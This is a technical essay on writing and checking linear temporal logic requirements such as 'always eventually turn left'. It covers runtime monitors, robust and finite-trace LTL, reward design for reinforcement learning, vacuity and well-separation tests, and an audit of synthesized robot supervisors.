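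One way to compute the verdict is formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For F turn left, a left turn leaves nothing to satisfy, so the formula becomes "true", and any other step leaves F turn left as it was. For GF turn left, the rewriting uses the equivalence

GF turn left = F turn left ∧ X GF turn left.

After a left turn, F turn left is satisfied and GF turn left remains. After any other step, F turn left ∧ GF turn left remains, which is equivalent to GF turn left. In both cases the monitor returns to its starting state, so it stores nothing about past steps and gives no verdict. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) prove in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* that progression gives correct verdicts, and they checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

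### Formulas that no monitor can decide

Some undecided runs can still reach a verdict as they continue, but others cannot. Bauer and colleagues call a finite run "ugly" for a formula if no finite continuation of it produces true or false. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly runs. Even the empty run is ugly for GF turn left, so the formula is not monitorable.

Non-monitorable formulas are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues tested 97 formulas based on a survey of frequently used specification patterns, and 43 (44%) were not monitorable. For exactly those 43, the smallest monitor has a single state and always outputs "undecided".

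Five of the 15 rules in the driving study (1, 4, 8, 10 and 13) have the form "whenever p happens, q eventually follows". No finite run can violate such a rule or confirm it, because p may happen again later without q. A finite run can confirm rule 7, which becomes true as soon as the car moves, and can violate any of the nine safety rules.

A finite run can show that a controller violates GF turn left if we also know how many internal states the controller has. A controller with 1,000 internal states that satisfies the formula in every environment must turn left at least once in any 1,000 steps. If the car goes 1,000 steps without a left turn, the controller therefore violates the formula in at least one environment, even though the observed run could still satisfy it.

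### Robust monitoring

Robust LTL, a variant by Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider, distinguishes degrees of violation by giving G p a value of four bits, rather than just true or false as in ordinary LTL. The bits record, in order, whether G p, FG p, GF p and F p hold. If p fails only at the first step, the value is 0111. If p holds only at every second step, it is 0011. If p holds once and never again, it is 0001.

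In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018) turn this into a monitor that outputs each bit as 0, 1 or "?". Their example is a drone that should always fly stably but takes off in strong wind. An ordinary monitor reports a violation at the first unstable step, and nothing the drone does later can change that. The robust monitor first outputs 0???. Once the drone steadies, the output becomes 0??1, which shows that the drone has flown stably at some point.

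All 97 benchmark formulas are monitorable in robust LTL, and for 76 of them the robust monitor has more distinct outputs than the ordinary one. The overhead is small. On the 54 formulas that both methods can monitor, robust monitors had about 1.5 times as many states on average as ordinary ones. Building a robust monitor took around 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary one, partly because the program had to start a Java virtual machine each time.

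The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a robust formula counts as monitorable if at least one of its four bits can always still be settled. For GF turn left, the monitor outputs ???? until the first left turn and ???1 from then on. The last bit is the verdict on F turn left, so an engineer learns that the car has turned left at least once. The other three bits all represent GF turn left and stay undecided.

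For "never turn left on red", the output is 0??1 both for a car that turned on red once in an hour of careful driving and for one that turns on red at every second step. On infinite traces, the two middle bits would distinguish these cars. Mascle and colleagues acknowledge that a finite run cannot provide this information.

Robust LTL also treats "if … then" differently, which matters for specifications with assumptions. In ordinary LTL, if a fails even once, G a → G b is satisfied no matter how often b fails. In robust LTL, if a fails only finitely often, the formula is fully satisfied only if b also fails at most finitely often.

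### Treating the last step as the end

Another approach is to change the logic so that every trace has a last step. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) studied this version in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. "Eventually" means at some step from the current one to the last, and "always" means at every step in that range. Every formula is either true or false once the trace has ended.

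This works well for tasks with a natural end, such as "turn left and then park", but it changes the meaning of GF turn left. The formula requires F turn left to hold at every step, including the last. Since no step follows the last one, the car must turn left at that step. That turn is also sufficient, because it makes F turn left hold at every earlier step. So on a finite trace, GF turn left means exactly "turn left at the last step".

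FG turn left means the same thing. It requires the car to turn left at every step from some point to the end, and turning left at the last step is enough. On a finite run, "again and again" and "from some point on, always" are therefore equivalent.

The next table uses a 600-step simulation (one minute at ten steps a second) to compare finite-trace LTL with two ways of extending the run to an infinite trace. The three-valued verdict on GF turn left is "undecided" in every row.

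| Left turns during the 600 steps | Finite-trace LTL | Repeat the last step for ever | Repeat the whole run for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| at steps 100 and 250 | fails | fails | holds |
| at every step except step 600 | fails | fails | holds |
| only at step 600 | holds | holds | holds |
| none | fails | fails | fails |

A car that turns left at steps 100 and 250 fails, while one that does nothing for 599 steps and then turns left passes. The first car would have passed if the tester had stopped its simulation at step 250. The result therefore depends on when the tester stops the simulation, which has nothing to do with how the car drives.

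Repeating the last step of a finite run for ever, as Alpern and Schneider do, always gives the same result for GF turn left as finite-trace LTL. Repeating the whole run satisfies the formula if the run contains even one left turn. A small change in how many steps are repeated can reverse the result. In an example from Mascle and colleagues, the desired event happens at the second-to-last step but not at the last. Repeating only the last step violates "always eventually", while repeating the last two satisfies it. They suggest that future monitors could report such possibilities instead of just "undecided".

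### Rewarding left turns

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a controller by trial and error. It receives a number, the reward, after each step and tries to maximize the total. The total over an infinite run could be infinite, so the usual method multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step that has passed.

The obvious way to teach "always eventually turn left" is to give a reward of 1 for each left turn. With γ = 0.99, a car that turns left at every step earns

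1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

A car that turns at steps 1, 51, 101 and so on earns 1 / (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), or about 2.5. Both cars satisfy GF turn left, but the one that drives in circles earns about 40 times as much reward.

| Controller | Discounted reward | GF turn left |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left at every step | 100 | holds |
| Turn left at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 6.4 | holds |
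| Turn left at steps 1, 2 and 3, then park for ever | 2.97 | fails |
| Turn left every 50 steps, starting at step 1 | 2.5 | holds |

The third row shows a more serious problem than the first. A car that makes three quick turns and never turns again earns more than one that turns regularly forever. A discount factor closer to 1 ranks these two cars correctly, but the reward still favours circling. With γ = 0.9999, turning at every step earns 10,000 and turning every 50 steps earns about 200. The reward depends on how often and how early the car turns left, but GF turn left does not require frequent or early turns.

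### Rewards made for "infinitely often"

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by making the reward depend on chance. For GF turn left, the run ends with a small probability 1 − ζ after each left turn and gives a reward of 1. Otherwise it continues with no reward. A car that turns left n times in total has an expected reward of 1 − ζⁿ. Because rewards are not discounted over time, a car that turns left infinitely often has an expected reward of exactly 1, however long it waits between turns.

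Eventual discounting, from a 2023 paper by Voloshin, Verma and Yue, gives much the same result without the random ending. It gives a reward of 1 for each left turn but applies the discount only when the car turns left, so waiting doesn't reduce the total reward. A car that turns left n times earns (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ). When γ = ζ, this total equals the reward from the random-ending construction divided by 1 − γ, so both constructions rank controllers the same way. With γ = 0.99, turning at every step and turning every 50 steps now both earn 100.

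Both constructions are meant to maximise the probability that the car turns left infinitely often, but they match this objective exactly only in the limit as ζ or γ approaches 1. Suppose a car can choose between two routes. On the first, each left turn has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking the steering for good. On the second, there is a 1% chance that the road is closed from the start, and otherwise the car can keep turning left for ever. The first route satisfies GF turn left with probability 0, because the steering is certain to break eventually. The second satisfies it with probability 0.99.

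With ζ = 0.99, the first route earns about 0.999 and the second 0.99, so the learner chooses the first, which always fails in the end. With ζ = 0.9999, the first earns about 0.91, so the learner correctly chooses the second. The choice switches at about ζ = 0.999. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) points out that such a critical value exists but depends on the environment's probabilities. Here it depends on how often the steering breaks, which the learner does not know in advance.

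Even with the right ζ, the reward reflects only what the formula specifies. If a traffic light has a 1% chance of being stuck on red forever, a car that waits for green earns at most 0.99, while a car that turns left at every step regardless of the light earns 1.

### What a learner can guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin asked which LTL formulas a program can learn to satisfy with a guarantee. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned controller's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples (observed steps) may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee must hold in every environment with finitely many states.

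They prove that this is possible exactly for "finitary" formulas, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trace decide whether the formula holds. "Turn left within 30 steps" is finitary. GF turn left is not, and neither is "never turn left on red", because a violation can come at any time. So the obstacle affects safety properties as well as liveness properties. Even "turn left at least once in every 30 steps" is not finitary, because the requirement continues forever.

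The proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. In a version of the proof's general construction for GF turn left, a car has a switch with two positions, and at first it turns left at every step in either position. At each step, one position has a probability p of locking the car into turning left forever. The other has the same probability of jamming the steering, after which the car never turns left again. The two environments differ only in which position has which effect.

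Until the car locks or jams, the learner sees nothing but left turns and can only guess which position is the good one. The probability of seeing neither event in N steps is at least (1 − p)^N. From this, Yang, Littman and Carbin derive the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 22 samples if p is 0.1, at least 2,302 if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The bound grows without limit as p approaches 0, even though the numbers of states and actions stay the same. If p is unknown, there is no way to determine whether the learner has enough samples.

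The researchers also ran existing algorithms, including the one by Hahn and colleagues, on the goal "eventually reach state h". They varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For every algorithm they tried, the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal controller 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell.

This is a worst-case result. Success in a finite number of trials carries no guarantee for an unknown environment, but this does not mean that learning usually fails. Yang, Littman and Carbin describe several ways round this limitation, each of which involves a trade-off.

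An engineer can use only finitary goals, but these don't constrain what happens after the last deadline. Another option is an algorithm that returns a controller and the best ε it can prove, though ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing. If the engineer knows from another source that p is at least 0.001, about 3,000 samples are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the car lock or jam. But this requires a lower bound on the smallest probability in the environment, which is hard to justify for a real road.

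The remaining option is to change the goal. In geometric LTL, for instance, each temporal operator applies only for a random length of time, so "eventually" has a deadline unknown to the learner. Yang, Littman and Carbin conjecture that goals such as Hahn and colleagues' reward with a fixed ζ are learnable with guarantees. The guarantee would apply to the reward, not the formula, and the two can conflict, as the two routes showed.

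A later paper by Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) translates LTL goals into average rewards so that the same controllers remain optimal. This removes the need to choose ζ, but the theorem still applies. Learning from average rewards also has no guarantees without further assumptions about the environment.

### Recent results on endless tasks

Researchers still train controllers for "infinitely often" goals and measure them on long but finite runs. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, a method that handles formulas absent from the controller's training. It translates the formula into a Büchi automaton and extracts the next subgoal, which consists of something to reach and things to avoid. The controller learns to achieve one subgoal at a time and treats avoidance as a hard constraint rather than a reward penalty.

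One test environment, ZoneEnv, contains a simulated robot that drives between coloured regions. Another, LetterWorld, is a 7 × 7 grid of letters. For the endless tasks, each run lasted ten times as long as in training, or 10,000 steps in ZoneEnv and 750 in LetterWorld. The researchers compared GenZ-LTL with two earlier methods, using 500 runs for each entry.

| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
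|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a, b and c again and again; never e, f or i | 102 rounds, 0% violations | 48 rounds, 9% | 23 rounds, 30% |
| Visit blue and green again and again; never yellow or magenta | 55 rounds, 7% | 30 rounds, 39% | 30 rounds, 37% |
| Visit blue, yellow and green again and again; never magenta | 33 rounds, 3% | 16 rounds, 38% | 15 rounds, 40% |
| Eventually stay in yellow for ever; never green, blue or magenta | 8,136 steps, 3% | 7,337 steps, 13% | 5,584 steps, 14% |

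The first task is in LetterWorld and the others are in ZoneEnv. The number of rounds is an average over runs without a violation. For the last task, the researchers counted back from the end of the run to find how long the robot had been continuously in yellow.

GenZ-LTL did better on every measure. Nothing a controller does later can undo a violation, but the number of rounds it completes doesn't show whether it will visit blue and green infinitely often. A controller that completes 55 rounds and then stops forever would fail the formula despite scoring well, and one that visits blue and green at ever longer intervals could satisfy it with a low score.

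The violation rates are also more worrying for an endless run. If the 7% risk in the blue and green task stayed the same for every further 10,000 steps, about half the runs would break the formula within 100,000 steps, and nearly all would if they continued long enough.

Guo and colleagues also had to put a time limit on "eventually" inside the method. If the robot does not reach a subgoal before a timeout, it switches to another. The timeout is based on the longest time a subgoal took at the end of training. If no subgoals are left, the method reports failure. The researchers note that a failure does not prove the formula impossible to satisfy, since a different order of subgoals might have worked.

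Their method also assumes that the robot's software already has the truth value of each proposition in every state, such as whether the robot is in a blue region. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses the case where a learner has to connect the formula's propositions to raw observations.

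## Checks that reveal a trivial pass

A model checker returns a counterexample that an engineer can study when a formula fails, but only a verdict when it holds, and that verdict is the same for a careful controller and a trivial one. Engineers have therefore developed further checks for specifications that seem correct. Some alter the formula and run the model checker again. Others examine the specification before any controller exists, or the controller once it is finished.

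### Replacing part of the formula

A controller satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. For example, if the left-turn light at a junction is broken and never turns green, every controller satisfies the response property G(green → F turn left) there, even one that never moves.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM gave the first formal treatment of the problem in 1997. They reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment.

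Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended the test to more expressive formulas. In its simplest form, the test takes a formula φ that has already passed and replaces one part of it, ψ, with the value least favourable to φ, written ⊥. This value is false if making ψ true can only help φ hold, and true if making ψ true can only keep φ from holding, as with the "if" part of an "if … then" statement. If the new formula φ[ψ ← ⊥] also holds, ψ made no difference.

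Replacing F turn left with false in the response property gives G(green → false), which means the light is never green. This formula holds at the broken light, which reveals that the original property passes vacuously there. At a working light the formula fails, and the counterexample gives the engineer a run in which the light is green and the property requires a turn.

Replacing "green" with true in the response property gives GF turn left. A car that turns left at every step satisfies both formulas, so the light makes no difference and the test shows that the car's pass is vacuous. A car that turns left after every green light and never on red also satisfies the response property, but it fails GF turn left if the light can stay red forever, so its pass is not vacuous.

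When GF turn left is the whole specification, the test can never report a vacuous pass. The only proposition in the formula is "turn left", and replacing it with false gives GF false, which no trace of any controller satisfies.

The test becomes useful again if the engineer writes the assumption about the light into the formula, as in GF green → GF turn left. Replacing GF green with true then shows whether the car's left turns depend on the light. They do not for the car that always turns left or the one that turns left once a minute, so the test catches both. Replacing "turn left" with false gives a formula that holds only if the light is green finitely often. The car that parks short of the detector satisfies it because its light never turns green, so the test catches that car too.

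### Vacuous passes among the fifteen driving rules

The same test shows that every pass is vacuous for the three trivial controllers scored on the driving rules. One car always stops, one always turns left, and one alternates between the two.

This is because these cars observe nothing, so they take the same actions in every environment. If such a car satisfies "whenever there is a pedestrian, eventually stop" in every environment, it must stop again and again in one where there is a pedestrian at every step. Its actions don't depend on the environment, so it also stops again and again when there are no pedestrians. Replacing "pedestrian" with true therefore leaves the rule satisfied. The same argument applies to every rule with a condition. Rule 6 has no condition and only lists the four permitted actions. None of the three cars ever goes straight, so replacing "go straight" with false leaves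 that rule satisfied too.

If only non-vacuous passes counted, all three controllers would score zero. But this scoring would be unfair, because good controllers also pass some rules vacuously. Suppose a car turns left only when the left-turn light is green and no car or pedestrian is in sight, and otherwise stops. It satisfies the rules about right turns vacuously because it never turns right. It also satisfies rule 2, "never turn left while a car is oncoming and the left-turn light is not green", vacuously, because it does not turn on red even on an empty road. But it passes rules 1 and 9 non-vacuously, because pedestrians and cars from the left affect what it does.

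The IBM group's claim that vacuous passes always indicate a problem does not hold for the broader definitions that followed. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note that verifiers do not consider every vacuity found in practice a problem, and that some definitions take a lot of computation to check. An engineer may therefore wait a long time for results of no interest. (Shoham Ben-David also co-wrote the IBM paper.) In the left-turn example, if the model guarantees that the light turns green again and again, a car that turns left after every green light satisfies GF turn left. The "green" in the response property then does not affect whether the property holds, although nothing is wrong with the car.

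A related check needs no controller. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* takes the idea of changing a formula and applies it to the specification itself. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, developed such checks for GR(1) and found that vacuities were common in benchmarks from the literature. Removing the vacuous elements sometimes made synthesis much faster. Rules 2, 11 and 15 of the driving study follow from other rules, and an engineer would want to find this kind of redundancy with such a check.

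### Trying a stronger formula

An engineer can also replace the operators instead of "turn left". Dropping F from GF turn left gives the stronger formula G turn left, "turn left at every step". The car that always turns left satisfies this formula too, which is a warning sign because no sensible driver could satisfy it.

It is hard to know which stronger formula to try. The car that turns left once a minute fails G turn left, so checking that formula does not reveal its trivial pass.

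*Beyond vacuity* (Chockler, Gurfinkel and Strichman, 2013) automates a search of this kind. The method starts from a formula in which "not" applies only to single propositions, and strengthens it by replacing some literals (propositions or their negations) with false. It then looks for the strongest formula that still holds, including combinations of the strengthened versions with "and", "or" and "not". The result is at least as strong as anything the vacuity test could find.

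Their method would not turn GF turn left into G turn left, because it replaces literals and leaves the temporal operators alone. But it does reach G turn left from rule 6, which is

G(stop ∨ turn left ∨ turn right ∨ go straight).

For the car that always turns left, three of the four literals can become false together, which leaves G turn left. For the stationary car, G stop remains. An engineer would know immediately from either formula what the controller does.

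Combining strengthened versions can reveal more. Suppose a faulty car turns left at every step on some runs and never moves on others. Neither G turn left nor G stop holds on every run. G(stop ∨ turn left) does, but it would also hold for a fairly normal car that mixes stops and left turns. G turn left ∨ G stop holds too, and it reveals the fault because it means that the car either turns left at every step of a run or never moves during it.

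The alternating car is harder to detect. The strengthened rule for it includes G(stop ∨ turn left), which is also true of a car that waits for green. Rule 6 mentions only actions, so no strengthened version of it can show whether the car's actions depend on the light.

### Testing the assumptions for sabotage

An engineer can run vacuity tests only on a controller that has already passed. When the controller comes from synthesis, the fault is often in the specification's assumptions, so the engineer can check those first.

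Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Automated Feedback For Unachievable High-Level Robot Behaviors*, show how a contradictory assumption can let an impossible task pass synthesis. A fire-fighting robot must never enter the porch but must keep visiting it, which is impossible. The specification also assumes that the robot both senses and does not sense a person at the same step. No environment can satisfy this assumption, so "if the assumptions hold, the robot does its job" is true of any robot. Synthesis therefore succeeds, and the resulting controller keeps the robot where it started.

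In a subtler version, the environment assumptions become contradictory only after the robot has been in the porch. The environment can meet them as long as the robot stays away, but the robot can win by going there and making them impossible to meet. Raman and Kress-Gazit's tool therefore analyses the assumptions and the requirements on the robot separately, and reports which of the two is faulty.

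The well-separation test is a general way to find assumptions that the system can break. A specification is well-separated if the system has no such opportunity. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, turn the question into an ordinary synthesis problem:

1. Keep all the assumptions about the environment.
2. Remove the system's initial conditions and safety guarantees, so that it may do anything.
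3. Replace its goals with GF false, which it can never achieve.
4. Check whether the system can still win from any state that the environment's assumptions allow.

A system with an impossible goal can win only by making an assumption fail. If it can win, the specification is not well-separated.

At the junction with the detector, the car can win even with an impossible goal, because it can park short of the detector and make the assumption GF green fail. The test therefore flags the specification before synthesis produces a controller that parks the car. It does not flag the version with the repaired assumption, because the light can always satisfy that assumption.

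Maoz and Ringert also classify failures by whether the system can break an assumption from the start or only from some later state, and by whether that assumption is an initial condition, a safety assumption or a liveness assumption. Their method finds a "core", a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem, so the engineer knows which lines to rewrite. They tried it on 79 specifications and found that non-well-separation was common.

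A flagged specification does not always lead to a bad controller, since synthesis may return one that does not prevent the environment from meeting any of its assumptions, even where it could. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert deliberately synthesize such controllers in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*.

A well-separated specification can still allow a bad controller. GF turn left on its own is well-separated because it has no assumptions to violate, but a car that always turns left satisfies it.

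### How a retry rule let robots give up

In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) ran both the well-separation test and a check of the finished controllers, so their results show how often the two agree. The controllers are supervisors, which choose a robot's next high-level action, such as "move" or "pick up". Each action eventually returns either completion or failure, and the supervisor then chooses another. The software turns the synthesized supervisor into an executable program for ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework.

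Failures make the specification hard to write because no supervisor can guarantee that the task will be finished if the environment may report failure every time. The researchers compared two ways to handle this problem.

The first, which they call Fair-Outcome, is an assumption about the environment:

GF(action active → X completed).

The assumption is meant to express that repeated attempts eventually succeed, but its "if … then" statement is also true at any step when the action is not active. If the robot has to log each failure before it retries, every logging step satisfies the statement, so the environment can make every attempt fail without violating the assumption.

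An obvious repair is to add a memory variable, "pending", that becomes true when the robot attempts an action and stays true until the action completes. The assumption becomes GF(pending → X completed), which logging steps no longer satisfy.

The repair creates a new loophole. After a failure, the supervisor can stop attempting the action. "Pending" then stays true forever, and the environment cannot report completion of an action that the robot never attempts. The assumption fails, so the supervisor no longer has to finish the task. This is the same kind of trivial pass as the parked car's, even though each step that led to it seemed reasonable.

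The second formulation, System-Goal, makes no such assumption. It changes the supervisor's own goal to

GF(goal reached ∨ an action has just failed).

The supervisor must reach its goal only if failures eventually stop, so failures that recur forever, even rarely, release it from that requirement. The Lego forklift's goal had the same form, with emergencies and obstacles in place of failures.

### Auditing the finished controller

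Conner and colleagues examine each synthesized supervisor with an auditor, a program that explores its states and transitions as a graph. The auditor makes three main checks:

- Protocol violations: the supervisor starts two actions at once, or an action does not report exactly one outcome, or an outcome arrives for an action that is not running.
- Deadlocks: a reachable state has no next state.
- Goal-unreachable traps: the supervisor can enter a loop from which no path leads to the goal.

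The auditor can also enforce a limit on immediate retries, but none of the case studies set one.

To find traps, the auditor groups states that can all reach one another. It marks each group that contains both a loop and the goal, then works backwards to mark every group that can reach one of these. Any loop left unmarked is a trap. The goal has to lie in a group with a loop because a recurring task is not achieved by reaching the goal once. (For a task that ends, the "finished" label stays true forever, so the final state counts as such a loop.)

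The researchers prove that a completed audit finds every defect of these kinds and reports no false ones. Without retry limits, the graph search takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions. The longest audit in the main experiments took 75 milliseconds, in a run that lasted 311 seconds.

In this check, the auditor asks whether the goal is still reachable if the environment cooperates. This differs from asking whether a formula holds on every trace. A careful car waiting at a red light passes because the light could turn green, while a parked car fails because it would stay parked whatever the light did.

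The auditor can also catch a car that gets past the vacuity test. Suppose a car makes ordinary rounds of the detector junction until it first sees a pedestrian, then parks short of the detector forever. It satisfies GF green → GF turn left on every trace. The pass is not vacuous, because the car satisfies the formula on some traces only because the assumption fails, and on others by turning left. The auditor finds the loop in which the car is parked.

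### Results in six comparisons

The experiments covered four domains: a coffee maker, with and without possible failures; a puzzle in which a farmer takes a wolf, a goat and some corn across two rivers; a simulated delivery robot, with and without doors to open; and a quadcopter. The table shows what each formulation produced, with and without the pending memory.

| Comparison | System-Goal | System-Goal with memory | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with memory |
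|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker, no failures | working controller | working controller | working controller | working controller |
| Coffee maker with failures | working controller | working controller | working controller | working controller |
| Two rivers | working controller | working controller | unrealizable | working controller |
| Delivery robot, no doors | working controller | working controller | unrealizable | trap |
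| Delivery robot with doors | working controller | working controller* | unrealizable* | trap* |
| Quadcopter | working controller | working controller | working controller | trap |

"Working controller" means the supervisor passed the audit and the software turned it into an executable program. The researchers tried two ways of encoding the actions, and an asterisk means only one of them produced a result within the time limit. The first row gives no information about failures, because the four formulations coincide when no action can fail.

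In the delivery task without doors, the robot had to fetch butter and bread from the kitchen and put them on the dining table. With Fair-Outcome and memory, one supervisor could enter a three-state loop in which the robot kept trying to place an item and never moved. That supervisor contained 12 traps. The researchers repeated the synthesis with 22 variable orderings for each of the two encodings, and all 44 supervisors had at least one trap.

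They also tried the obvious remedy of adding a goal that the supervisor keep retrying any pending action. This did not fix the problem, because once the supervisor has made the assumption fail, it no longer has to meet the new goal or the old one.

The synthesis itself showed no clear sign of a problem. For this robot, the trapped versions' peak memory use in the symbolic computation was within 6% of that of the System-Goal versions without pending memory. The trapped versions took 1.4 to 2 times as long, but harmless changes to the variable order could also alter the time considerably.

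The well-separation test flagged every specification that led to a trap. It also flagged several that did not, including the two-rivers puzzle with Fair-Outcome and memory, and every System-Goal specification for the delivery robot that it finished checking.

For the robot without doors, Conner and colleagues traced the System-Goal warnings to an assumption that the robot never carries two items at once. A system requirement forbade the supervisor to pick up a second item, but the test removes the system's requirements, so it allowed the robot to pick up two items and break the assumption. When they rewrote the assumption to restrict the next state rather than the current one, the warnings disappeared and the supervisors did not change. The Fair-Outcome specifications with memory remained flagged, and their supervisors still had traps.

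So a warning from the well-separation test is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence that a particular controller is bad. The software in this study reports such warnings and continues, whereas a confirmed defect in the audit stops it from building the program. The test can also be slow. For a hand-written specification of the robot with doors, synthesis took about 65 minutes, but the well-separation test had not finished after 12 hours.

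The other question in the study was whether the encoding affects the cost of synthesis. "One-hot" uses a separate proposition for each action, and "enumerated" uses a single number to select the action. These are the results for System-Goal without memory, the only formulation that worked in all six comparisons with both encodings:

| Comparison | Time, one-hot | Time, enumerated | States after simplification, one-hot / enumerated |
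|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker, no failures | 0.081 ms | 0.050 ms | 3.5 / 4 |
| Coffee maker with failures | 2.149 ms | 0.059 ms | 3 / 4 |
| Two rivers | 54 ms | 91 ms | 23 / 23 |
| Delivery robot, no doors | 449 s | 149 s | 19 / 19 |
| Delivery robot with doors | 25,842 s | 235 s | 27 / 27 |
| Quadcopter | 19.7 s | 9.3 s | 76.7 / 106 |

The times show how long it took to decide whether the specification is realizable. Most entries are averages over random orderings of the variables, so some state counts are not whole numbers. The row for the robot with doors comes from a single ordering, so its hundredfold difference is only a rough indication. Enumerated encoding was faster in five of the six comparisons. Conner and colleagues recommend using it together with System-Goal and an audit.

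The researchers flew a quadcopter called PiHawk more than a dozen times, using System-Goal supervisors in both encodings. Both versions completed the task, which was to plan and fly a course through four gates and return home. On several flights the external tracking system briefly lost the drone, and the supervisor logged the failure, landed the drone and switched off the motors as intended. The researchers did not systematically record how many flights of each version succeeded, and they present the flights as qualitative evidence. For the quadcopter, the audit counted both "finished" and "failed" as goals, so a clean audit meant that the supervisor could always still end the flight, including by aborting it.

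A clean audit does not show that the robot will reach its goal, because the auditor does not flag a supervisor that loops forever without taking an available exit.

### Which check finds which controller

The next table applies the checks to five trivial left-turn controllers. The first three drive at a junction where the light changes independently of the car and may stay red forever. The other two drive at the junction with the detector. A dash means the car fails GF turn left, so there is no pass to examine.

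| Check | Always turns left | Turns left once a minute | Turns at every thousandth green light | Parks short of the detector | Parks there after seeing a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity test on GF turn left | missed | missed | – | – | – |
| Strengthening GF turn left to G turn left | caught | missed | – | – | – |
| Vacuity test on GF green → GF turn left | caught | caught | missed | caught | missed |
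| Well-separation test | missed | missed | missed | specification flagged | specification flagged |
| Auditor, with a left turn as the goal | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |

The auditor misses the first two cars because a car that keeps turning left keeps reaching its goal, regardless of traffic. The car that lets 999 green lights go by passes every check because it responds to the light and a left turn always remains reachable, so only a stricter requirement would exclude it.

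## Writing a left-turn requirement that excludes the trivial controllers

A left-turn requirement with four clauses excludes the car that uses only every thousandth green light, along with nearly all the other trivial controllers.

Take the junction with a detector again, where the light turns green only for a car waiting at the stop line. One lane leads up to the line, and after a left turn the car can drive round the block and come back. The clauses use these propositions:

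| Proposition | True at a step if |
|---|---|
| green | the left-turn light is green |
| clear | no car or pedestrian will get in the way during a left turn that starts now |
| request | the passenger or the route planner asks for a left turn |
| at line | the car is at the stop line |
| begin | the car starts a left turn |
| done | the car's position shows that it has just entered the road on the left |

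A left turn takes about four seconds, or 40 steps, so the action "begin" replaces "turn left". Once a turn has begun, the steering software completes it unless the controller stops the car.

### Clause 1: begin only on green and with a clear road

G(begin → green ∧ clear)

The clause restricts only the start of the turn. If it applied to all 40 steps, a light that changed halfway through would force the car to stop in the middle of the junction. "Clear" therefore has to cover the next four seconds as well as the present moment.

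Wongpiromsarn, Karaman and Frazzoli show how to define such a condition in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Environments*. They wrote LTL formulas for the road rules of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars. Before a left turn, the car monitors the junction and, in each lane without a stop line, the stretch from which another car could arrive within a set time. For a four-second turn and a speed limit of 50 km/h, that stretch is about 56 metres long. If other drivers may break the limit, the researchers suggest calculating the length from their vehicles' top speed instead.

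In Yang and colleagues' published modules, the action follows the light by one step. If the light can change at any step, a controller like this can satisfy clause 1 only by never turning. An engineer can either let the controller respond within the same step or shift the clause by one step, to G(¬(green ∧ clear) → X ¬begin). The shifted clause lets a turn begin a tenth of a second after the light has changed, which matters little if a yellow phase follows the green.

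Clause 1 excludes every controller that ignores the light, such as the car that turns left once a minute. It still allows a car that never moves, one that circles the block on green, and the one that waits for the thousandth green light.

### Clause 2: every request leads to a completed turn

G(request → F(begin ∧ F done))

This is a response property. It includes "begin" so that a turn already under way when the request arrives does not count as a response.

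This half of the requirement is easy to lose when translating from English. The competition's rule said that the vehicle "always completes a left turn" when the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' formula for this rule only requires the car to stand still while there is traffic in the monitored area. Its "if" part also contains an "until" that is true only if the car goes on to complete the turn, so a car that waits at the line forever satisfies the formula vacuously.

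A separate formula in their specification requires the car to eventually come within a certain distance of the next checkpoint, in a lane with the right direction. Because the formula depends on the car's position, a car that repeats a command with its wheels jammed cannot satisfy it. A car that reaches the checkpoint by making three right turns can still satisfy it, which may be acceptable to the passenger.

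Because the light may stay red for ever, the clause needs the repaired assumption for this junction, extended to traffic:

GF((green ∧ clear) ∨ ¬at line).

Under this assumption, clause 2 excludes the parked cars and a car that begins its turn but stops halfway. The car that waits for the thousandth green light and the car that circles the block still satisfy the clause.

### Clause 3: begin within 30 steps of a continuous opportunity

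Let "pending" be true from each request until the next left turn begins, counting both of those steps. A step is wasted if a turn is pending and possible but the car does not begin it:

wasted = pending ∧ at line ∧ green ∧ clear ∧ ¬begin.

Clause 3 forbids 30 wasted steps in a row:

G ¬(wasted ∧ X wasted ∧ … ∧ X²⁹ wasted).

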